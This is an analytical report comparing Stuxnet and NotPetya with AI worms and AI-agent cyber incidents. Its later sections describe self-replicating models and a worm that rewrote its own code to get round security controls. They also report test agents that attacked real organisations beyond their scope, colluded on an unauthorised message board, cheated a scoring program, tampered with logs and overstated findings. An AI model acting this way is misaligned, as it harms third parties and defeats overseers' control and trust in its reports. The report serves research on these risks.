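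Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. The version released in March 2010 accounted for 69% of the 12,000, although the samples show only one initial infection with it. An almost identical version released in April began with five initial infections and spread much less. The samples may be unrepresentative, but the difference suggests that where Stuxnet started affected its spread more than its code did.

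Langner argues that Stuxnet's spreading code worked as designed, and that the worm left Natanz because the network of trusted partners was much larger than one plant. Contractors who worked at Natanz also worked for other clients. A contractor might take an infected laptop to a cement plant, where other contractors would pick up the worm and carry it to their own clients. The worm could also spread through the private connections some of these companies had to offices abroad. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet "escape" onto the internet, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and could not pass the worm to a laptop. Stuxnet also never tried random addresses, as Code Red had.

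Langner also argues that the attackers expected and accepted this. Stuxnet sent its makers the names and addresses of infected computers, so they could watch it spread and might learn about other nuclear sites. Symantec concludes more cautiously that the attackers may have considered infections elsewhere necessary to reach their target. Both base their conclusions on the code, and neither had evidence of what the attackers discussed.

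The attackers could not have fully recalled Stuxnet. Symantec found a routine that removed it from Windows computers, but Langner found nothing in the worm that could disable the sabotage code on controllers that were already infected. Iran's block then cut off the attackers' remaining online control, so Stuxnet ran without their control from then on.

*After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017) calls the worm "an extremely precise weapon" and states that it never endangered lives or the environment. Rowe mentions an Iranian allegation that an exploding centrifuge killed a worker, though he does not treat it as established. He also objects to calling the attack clean, because people far from Natanz had to find and remove the worm.

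Rowe puts the total collateral damage at $2.9 million or more. Cleaning infected computers accounts for only about $277,000 of that. He adds $1 million for analysing the worm, $1 million for crimes that reused its methods, $100,000 for attempts to trace its makers and $500,000 for Iran's ineffective retaliation against American targets.

The clean-up figure is little more than a guess. Rowe assumes 10 million infected computers, a hundred times Symantec's count, and one second of a user's time for each at $100 an hour. With Symantec's count, the same method gives less than $3,000. But if each of those 100,000 computers took an hour to check and clean, the total would be $10 million. The estimate is most useful for showing that even a harmless copy imposes some cost on the computer's owner, especially before anyone knows it is harmless.

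### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, computers across Ukraine restarted and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin to unlock their files. The demand was a pretence, since the attackers had no practical way to unlock the machines even if a victim paid. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility.

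NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine commonly use to file their taxes. The attackers had taken control of its developer's update system, so customers received the malware from a supplier they trusted. Inside a company, it copied itself across the internal network. It could use a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, but it also collected passwords from infected computers, so one vulnerable computer could expose others that were fully patched.

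Most of NotPetya's victims were in Ukraine, and many were civilian. They included banks, hospitals, airports, power companies and the postal service. Staff at Chernobyl had to check radiation levels by hand. A senior Ukrainian official estimated that the malware had wiped a tenth of the country's computers.

NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine mainly because companies connect their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. Like Stuxnet, it did not search the internet at random for new victims, yet within a day Microsoft had detected it in 64 countries besides Ukraine.

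The Danish shipping company Maersk is the best-documented case. Andy Greenberg, a journalist at *Wired*, reported in 2018 that Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa at the request of a local finance executive, which gave NotPetya a way into the company's worldwide network. Trucks queued outside its port terminals on several continents, and the company had to reinstall 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers. Maersk lost every online copy of one essential directory except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected.

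Links between separate companies also helped NotPetya spread. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, had to postpone some operations. It later alleged in a lawsuit that the worm had arrived through a private connection to Nuance, which supplied its dictation software. The worm also reached Russia, where the state oil company Rosneft reported an attack.

Greenberg collected loss figures for six of the large companies:

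| Company | Business | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines, US | $870 million |
| FedEx, through TNT Express | Deliveries, US and Europe | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials, France | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping, Denmark | Up to $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food, US | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods, UK | $129 million |

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser during the attack, confirmed to Greenberg. The White House did not publish its method or a breakdown, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

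The six losses in the table add up to about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The rest would have to come from victims in Ukraine, smaller firms and companies that never published a figure, which is plausible but unproven.

Company losses are also difficult to add up. They combine repair costs with lost sales, and some of those sales will have gone to competitors, so the loss to the whole economy may be smaller. The totals also depend on accounting choices. Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, compared with the $870 million in the table. On the other hand, many small firms had no reason to report their losses. The figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. Even the $2.3 billion is several hundred times Rowe's estimate for Stuxnet.

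Whether the attackers expected NotPetya to do this much harm abroad matters for judging them, but researchers disagreed about it. ESET, a Slovak security company that studied the attack closely, thought the attackers had underestimated how far it would spread. NotPetya did not search for targets at random, which supports this view. So does the damage to Russian companies, which a Russian attacker would presumably have wanted to avoid.

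Craig Williams, a researcher at Cisco, told Greenberg that it was wishful thinking to call the spread accidental. He read the attack as a warning to anyone who did business in Ukraine. The choice of M.E.Doc fits this interpretation, because foreign firms with Ukrainian offices used it too. ESET also found that for weeks before the attack, a hidden function in M.E.Doc had been able to send the attackers the official registration number of each company that used it. The attackers could therefore have learned which companies they were about to hit, but they did not limit the attack to a few.

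They also had a recent warning in May 2017, when the WannaCry worm used the same Windows flaw to spread around the world in a day and disrupted hospitals in Britain.

The attackers must have foreseen harm to Ukrainian civilians, since M.E.Doc's customers were mostly ordinary businesses. Some harm abroad was also easy to foresee. Its scale may well have surprised the attackers, but the evidence suggests they accepted the risk. Accepting such a risk is relevant to whether an attack is indiscriminate under the law of war.

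### What separates the two cases

Stuxnet and NotPetya spread in similar ways. Both began with organisations connected to one country, moved through trusted networks, and reached other countries through business links. The difference in harm came mainly from what each program did after it arrived.

Stuxnet checked for its intended target before it sabotaged anything, so at a cement plant without the right controllers and drives, it only left an unwanted program to remove. NotPetya had no comparable check and treated nearly every Windows computer it could enter as a target, so it could have wiped the same plant's whole office network. The failure to confine NotPetya's spread caused most of its foreign losses.

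Stuxnet's check worked partly because very few places in the world would have had its target's combination of controllers, drives and motor speeds. Few military computers are so distinctive. Rowe notes that an internet address registered to a military may be used by a hospital or a housing complex, and that an enemy can set up decoys or disguise the real target.

The check also required effort that another attacker might not make. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and Langner believes they must have tested the worm on a working copy of its centrifuges. He warned that attackers who borrowed from Stuxnet would probably care less about collateral damage. NotPetya's makers seem to have had the means to be more selective, since they could find out which companies had installed M.E.Doc.

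## What changes when self-spreading software carries an AI model?

Slammer, Stuxnet and NotPetya could enter a machine only by the methods their makers had written into them. Slammer needed one particular flaw in Microsoft's database software, so it ran out of machines to infect after about 75,000. This limit protected every other computer on the internet, though Slammer's author probably did not intend it as a safeguard. An AI worm, which uses an AI model to decide how to spread to each new machine, may get past this kind of limit. If one approach fails, the model can examine the error, look for another weakness and try again.

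A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and usually needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU) to run at a useful speed. Most office computers and household devices lack one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on servers they control, where they can refuse a request or close an account. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. A worm could install an open-weight model on hijacked computers and run it without any company's permission, while the computers' owners pay for the hardware and electricity.

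In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the ability to replicate into four parts: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, copying the model to new computers, and keeping it running there. They tested five leading models and found that the models could do many of the separate tasks but posed no credible threat of self-replication at that time. In 2026 researchers began to test models on whole chains of these tasks.

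### An AI worm on a test network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports the most detailed of these tests. Researchers from the University of Toronto and three other institutions built an AI worm and released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and smart devices. Each run lasted seven days, with no human help. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, and it started with no information about the network's layout or flaws.

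In an average run on a network of 33 machines, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines (70.0%) and started copies of itself on 20.4 (61.8%). The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The paper gives the share of the network taken over as 73.8%, but that figure comes from dividing the machines taken over by the weaknesses identified (23.1 of 31.3) rather than by the total number of machines.

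Individual attempts failed more often than these averages suggest. The table combines all 15 runs.

| Stage of the attempt | Attempts that got this far | Share of previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 954 | | 100% |
| Identified the weakness correctly | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Took full control of the machine | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Started a working copy | 306 | 88% | 32% |

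The worm failed most often when turning a correct diagnosis into a working attack. In about two-thirds of those failures, the model chose a suitable technique but carried it out incorrectly.

The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different machine. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (2/3)^n, or 56% after two attempts and 87% after five. In the experiment the attempts were not independent, because some machines were harder to enter than others, and the spread slowed once mainly the hard ones remained. Still, a model may try a different method each time, whereas an ordinary worm gains nothing by repeating one that does not work on the machine.

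The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm could look up published information about the flaws, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. An ordinary worm would have needed a new version from its author to exploit them. This ability could leave owners less time to install patches, and NotPetya did enormous damage more than three months after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. However, the published information included attack instructions for two of the three machines, so the result does not show that the worm could discover an unknown flaw.

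The percentages do not predict what would happen in a real company, because the researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine and installed no antivirus program, active firewall or other defence. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

The main runs did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. To save hardware, the researchers let every copy use a shared pool of GPUs, which they acknowledge may have made the spread look faster. They separately tested installing the model on captured GPU machines, which worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence that a worm could run entirely on stolen hardware therefore combines two experiments.

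The worm sometimes rewrote parts of its own code to get round security controls on the simulated machines. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on any limit the worm could reach, so they used controls outside the simulated machines to keep the network isolated. An attacker who releases a worm on the internet has no such outside controls. Stuxnet's makers could give it an expiry date and a narrow target check without worrying that it would edit them, but the makers of an AI worm could be less sure that it would leave such limits in place.

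A model might also help confine the software, for example by recognising that a computer belongs to a hospital and leaving it alone. The experiment offers no evidence on this, because its goal was to capture as many machines as possible.

### Copies that are not always copies

Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies AI risks, published its own tests on 7 May 2026. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba on computers with planted flaws, according to Euronews (2026). Each model had to break into a computer, install a working AI model on it and start that model.

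Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, which the website Live in the Future treats as a result on weak targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their models here, so Claude and GPT must have installed some other model rather than copies of themselves.

Qwen's weights are public, so it could make a true copy of itself. The Slop News, a minor news site, reported that in one trial Qwen3.6-27B spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction. Palisade stopped the trial after three stages, while the last copy was still running. The model needs a high-end GPU, which few computers have. This matters more than distance, since software can be copied to another country as easily as to a nearby computer.

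### Television boxes

Anthropic studied whether a model could manage without such hardware and published its study on 12 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three experiments, each testing a different part of the problem.

In the first experiment, Anthropic bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and connected them so that each ran part of one model, Gemma4-26B-A4B. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 100-word answer would take five or six minutes. The experiment showed that about $825 worth of household devices can run a model too big for any one of them, but it did not involve any spreading.

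The second experiment tested whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, did so on eight of nine types, from small developer boards to Apple computers and data-centre chips. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate tasks that replication requires but could not reliably complete the whole sequence.

Anthropic built a closed network of eight simulated Android devices and placed an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to find another device, transfer its files, set up a model there and repeat the process. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* adds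 that the researchers had left the devices without password protection, so the worm could enter them with little effort.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that could not have done GLM-5.2's job. Anthropic therefore showed that a large model can direct the spread and that small models can run on cheap devices, but not that one model can do both.

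Palisade's result is consistent with this. Qwen3.6-27B also has fewer than 30 billion parameters and did copy itself, but it succeeded in only a third of its attempts and had a high-end GPU on each machine. Anthropic was asking for reliable replication on household devices.

Anthropic forecasts that a model with no more than 30 billion parameters could be capable enough to finish the test by the end of 2026. The company compared the capability needed with how quickly small models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expects small models that spread their own weights to follow soon afterwards.

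As of late October 2026, the forecast's date had not yet arrived. Even if a small model reaches GLM-5.2's score by then, it might not match GLM-5.2 at this task, since the index measures general ability. But the Toronto worm suggests that a model may not need to improve much by itself. Its researchers gave an older, fairly small model special tools, an organised memory and guidance for each step, and found that these made up for many of the gaps in the model's knowledge. Someone could do the same for the small models that failed Anthropic's test.

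### The agent that Symantec captured

Researchers controlled all of these experiments. On 21 October 2026, Symantec described an agent that criminals had apparently built. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model on the internet, and during the summer the agent's operators sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

The instructions allowed the model to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) lists its tasks, which included searching the internet for vulnerable systems, stealing databases and passwords, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The operators supplied about 74 tools and named the unsupervised setting "Skynet", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.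 They also tried to keep the model from refusing by describing password theft as ordinary programming work.

This agent is not quite an AI worm, because it uses models that other people are already running and does not need to install one on captured hardware. The owner of the hijacked model pays for the agent's computing time, and the agent's operators stay anonymous. The agent also looks for more exposed models and stolen access keys, which it could use to continue the search. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's view that the design seems "meant to sustain itself".

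Symantec's evidence shows what the operators wanted but very little about what they achieved. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the decoy recorded the instructions but ran none of the tools. It therefore could not show whether a real model would have obeyed, how many of the 100,000 steps it would have completed or whether any break-in would have worked. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for exposed models and trying stolen keys, so the total does not measure this agent's attacks or victims. Symantec did not say how many victims or attackers there were, so TechRadar's description of the campaign as "rather widespread" goes further than the evidence.

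The evidence that criminals hijack models in general is better. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the security company Zenity Labs observed three operators taking over exposed model servers between March and May. One directed an automated attack at a working French auction site. Two other companies, SentinelLabs and Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable servers across 130 countries that were running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. About half of the servers could take actions as well as write text.

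The captured agent reportedly had instructions to search the whole internet for anything vulnerable, rather than to attack a specific victim. For bystanders, this matters more than the agent's technical skill, which Symantec did not consider new. It fits Pandya's claim that "anyone and everyone is a target" in cyberspace, at least as a description of what these criminals intended.

### How strong the practical objections are

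Many security experts doubt that AI worms are an immediate danger, mainly because the models are so large. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, and even a small model of four gigabytes is about ten million times that size.

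This objection is strong against a worm that copies a leading model from machine to machine, but weaker against the Toronto design, in which only five of the 33 machines had a GPU. Copies on the other machines sent their queries to one that could run the model, so most machines needed only the worm's ordinary program files. Anthropic also points out that infected devices could download a model from a public website rather than from each other. That would still create a lot of traffic, which could reveal the worm on a company network, since companies often monitor theirs, but hardly anyone monitors a television box at home.

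Slow operation is another weakness. Anthropic estimated that setting up Qwen3.5-9B at the television boxes' speed would take 28 to 51 hours, and that the larger Gemma model would take 71 to 150. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices, at 28 hours each, would take one agent about 6,300 years. But a worm's copies work in parallel, and one machine becomes two million in about 21 doublings. If the number doubled every three days, that would take about nine weeks, assuming the worm kept finding devices it could enter and lost none of them. Scripps reports that Anthropic expects each doubling to take days.

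The figure of two million devices has a precedent in Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked devices without an AI model, which infected more than that many, mostly Android television boxes. Anthropic estimated that a network of this size could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model but would have only as much computing power as 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Tom's Hardware rightly finds that amount of computing power unimpressive. Criminals who wanted computing power could get it more easily by hijacking a few exposed servers, as Symantec's agent was supposed to do.

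Patching still works, but not against everything. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) points out that a worm still needs a way in, and that adding an AI model does not create one on a properly secured machine. But the Toronto worm also used weak passwords and badly configured services, which a software patch may not fix. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Scripps that many cheap devices cannot be patched, so their owners can only replace them.

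Together, the objections make a worldwide AI worm on household devices unlikely in the next few months. They apply less strongly to a company or military network that has some GPUs and many neglected machines. An attacker could also use ordinary code for routine steps and consult a model only when those steps fail. Tom's Hardware considers this approach a real concern. Such a worm would be faster and quieter than any the researchers tested.

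### Stopping a worm that has no centre

The police often stop a network of hijacked computers by seizing the servers that criminals use to control it. An AI company can close the accounts of attackers who use its model. An AI worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines needs neither those servers nor an account. Anthropic says such a worm is hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off", as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

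Symantec's agent is easier to disrupt, but how to do it depends on which model the agent has hijacked. If it uses a stolen key to a commercial model, the provider can cancel the key. If it uses a model on somebody's own server, only the owner or the hosting company can cut it off, and the owner may first have to notice an unusual bill or a slow machine.

The lack of central control is a problem for the attacker too. After Iran cut Stuxnet off from its makers, the worm could only follow its fixed instructions, but an AI worm in the same position could keep choosing new targets and methods. A government that released one in a war might be unable to recall it after a ceasefire.

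Schneier argues that people can stop a runaway AI because it runs on equipment they can switch off. That is true of each machine, but switching off two million television boxes would depend on about as many owners, most of whom would not know that anything was wrong. His larger point is that AI companies should be liable for the harm their products do, instead of leaving device makers and internet providers to deal with it.

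A worm without a central server can still have weak points. The Toronto researchers write that disabling some infected machines would not stop their worm, because the remaining copies could switch to other GPUs and reinfect cleaned machines. But a copy that cannot reach any model cannot plan an attack, so defenders on that network would gain most by finding the few machines with GPUs. Spreading the model over many cheap devices would remove this weakness but make the worm extremely slow.

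Defenders also do not have to reach every copy. Under Rowe's condition, they only need to keep the average below one new infection per infected machine. If infections double every three days, an infected machine infects another about every four days. Owners and internet providers would therefore have to clean machines, on average, within about four days of infection, compared with about 12 seconds for Slammer. A company with security staff could achieve that, but it is much less realistic for a television box whose owner never learns of the infection. Restarting or resetting the box would help only briefly if the worm could get back in the same way.

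## Do AI agents keep to the targets they are given in cyber operations?

The Toronto worm was instructed to capture every machine it could, so no machine on its network was out of bounds. Most attackers want something narrower, such as one company's files, and whether an AI agent stops there matters to everyone else. In some operations a person picks the targets and the agent keeps to them, while in others the attacker lets the agent pick. An agent can also stray beyond its authorised scope, which is the set of systems it is allowed to touch and actions it is allowed to take. Only straying is a failure of confinement, but outsiders can be harmed in all three cases.

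### Attacks in which people chose the targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

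People selected these targets and entered them into the system. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

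The 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not its control over targets. Someone who spends ten minutes on an operation can still decide which organisation it hits. Inside a network, though, Claude decided which systems to try, while the operators reviewed the stolen passwords and authorised access to the particularly sensitive systems. An attack on one company can also affect others, because its network may hold customers' data or lead to its contractors, as many of NotPetya's victims discovered.

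Claude also often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also weaken the human approvals, because the operators relied on Claude's own reports. Operators might approve an attack on the wrong system if they didn't check its claims, but checking every claim would take up some of the time the agent had saved.

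Anthropic mentions no attack on an organisation that the operators had not chosen. This is only weak evidence that Claude kept to its targets, because Anthropic was investigating to find and stop the attackers, not to measure whether Claude went beyond those targets. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, and it named no victims in the report, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

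### Attacks that leave more to the agents

There is less evidence of attackers who let agents pick the victims. Symantec's decoy captured the instructions for one such attack but not its results.

In early September 2026, Google's threat analysts had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November, Google announced in its next quarterly report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), that attackers had automated both finding and exploiting software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

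The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. It held exploit_agent, a system of several AI agents that attacks websites that have not yet installed a newly published security update. No person has to act between the update's release and the attack. But someone may have chosen the victims, or at least narrowed the range of targets, because records on the server suggest an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

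The server also held stolen data. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google did not explicitly link the thefts to exploit_agent's attacks or say how many victims there were. A comment in one of the system's files called it a "pilot".

Two other cases come closer to agents choosing victims. In one, from August 2026, attackers exploited flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program. Within four days of the flaws' disclosure, they had apparently used an AI model to develop the attack and help select targets, according to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026). It is unclear how much of the selection the model did by itself.

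In the other case, from the second quarter of 2026, an attacker took over one organisation's cloud systems and ran a group of agents from there. The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems without manual help. Help Net Security reported in September that the attacker obtained thousands of third parties' passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. An attacker working this way no longer has to consider each victim individually.

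With many of the tools in Google's November report, a person still chooses the target and the objective. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* explains that attackers give both to a system such as ARTEX, which is based on security-testing software, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in healthcare, energy, government and other sectors. Because attackers choose the targets, an agent can attack a hospital while keeping to the target it was given.

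The owners of hijacked AI models can also face large bills. Help Net Security reports that in the worst cases Google's incident responders handled in 2026, charges reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the company's findings and also promotes its own AI security product. The headline overstates the evidence, because Google distinguished what it had observed from attacks that are autonomous at every stage, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, or by about the middle of May 2027.

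John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that attackers still mostly go after "known, unfixed issues", but much faster and at a larger scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). If agents search for such weaknesses by themselves, the victims will tend to be those who are slow to install updates. Pandya's claim that everyone is a target would then be close to accurate, even if the attacker has nothing against most of the people affected.

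### Outsiders affected by agents in tests

The best evidence that AI agents stray from their targets comes from AI companies and government testers, who give agents hacking exercises to measure their capabilities. In the summer of 2026, agents in several of these exercises reached real organisations.

The largest incident affected Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's working systems during a hacking test called ExploitGym, although it was not their assigned target. According to OpenAI, an internal research model was mainly responsible, the models had reduced safeguards, and their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

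Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs.

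The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to participate.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later reported that, besides Hugging Face, the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. The agents also used a system that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unprotected. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a statement to Reuters in which Modal's chief technology officer said the company's own platform was not compromised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking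 out of their test environments. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs. In each, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's computers and ended up inside a real organisation's systems:

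- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm it found.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for programmers, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not been aiming at, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.
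- In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident after a much larger search of its records. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

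AI models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July during hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute ran the exercises 122 times with seven models and found the actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to the institute's report, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

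Some agents sent malicious files to real people, and some left accounts and materials on the internet that later agents could reuse. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a maintainer of a software project to accept harmful code, which the maintainer rejected, according to Scientific American. Willison quotes the institute as saying that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

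The institute later tested similar behaviour in a full simulation, where no outsider could be hurt. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Nobody had requested these attacks, which would have reached victims through software the victims trusted, as NotPetya did.

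### Why the rates cannot be compared

Dividing the number of cases by the total gives very different rates:

| Case | Cases counted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | About 700 agents | About 1,200 agents | 58% |
| Anthropic's July review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
| UK institute's July tests | 10 runs | 122 runs | 8.2% |
| UK institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra | Not given here | Runs with this model | 29.2% |
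| UK institute's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given here | Runs with this model | 6.3% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's agents are thousands of times more likely to stray. The 58% describes agents within a single incident. They could read each other's messages, so one agent's plan could draw in hundreds of others, and the 700 agents are not independent cases. Anthropic's total covers a large number of runs that had some possible route to the internet, and nothing of this kind happened in most of them.

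The incident rate depends heavily on the total used to calculate it. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. Its later search brought the count to four in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, even though it includes one more incident.

Pooling results across models can also hide differences between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs in which a model strayed in the UK institute's July tests must have been Mythos 5's. If each of the seven models had about 17 runs, Mythos 5 strayed in roughly half of its runs.

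The tests also differed in how agents reached the internet. Anthropic's partner left a connection open by mistake, and Anthropic told Claude there was none. The UK institute deliberately turned on internet access. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be closed.

All of these tests ran at least some models without the usual safeguards, because the testers wanted to know what the models could do. Anthropic's models had gone through safety training but lacked its products' filters and monitoring, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour it found. The exercises also rewarded breaking into computers, which gives an agent far more reason to attack than ordinary office work does. The rates therefore don't predict how often a released product will attack a third party.

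The most meaningful comparison is between the two models in the simulation, where GPT-6 Astra completed an attack more than four times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the count excludes failed attempts, Astra may have been more willing to leave its scope, or merely better at completing the attacks it started.

### Three explanations for straying

Unclear instructions from testers may explain why some agents went outside their scope, but they do not explain every case. Anthropic had set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret information, and it thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But misunderstood instructions do not explain why OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, and plain instructions did not fully stop the interference in *ClashBench*.

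Another possibility is that the test set-ups were at fault. If so, incidents should cluster in badly built tests, and an agent should stop when it learns that its target is real. The first prediction fits Anthropic's four incidents, which all involved one partner. The second has mixed support. Anthropic's internal research model ended its attack when it worked out that the target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised this in all four of its runs but carried on, in two of them after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.

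The remaining explanation is that agents pursue a goal past the limits people intended. Schneier calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. If this explanation is right, agents will stray mainly when the permitted route is blocked, and some will continue after recognising a limit or try to hide what they did. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the fictional target. The Hugging Face agents fit this explanation even better, since they spent days working to deceive the scoring program.

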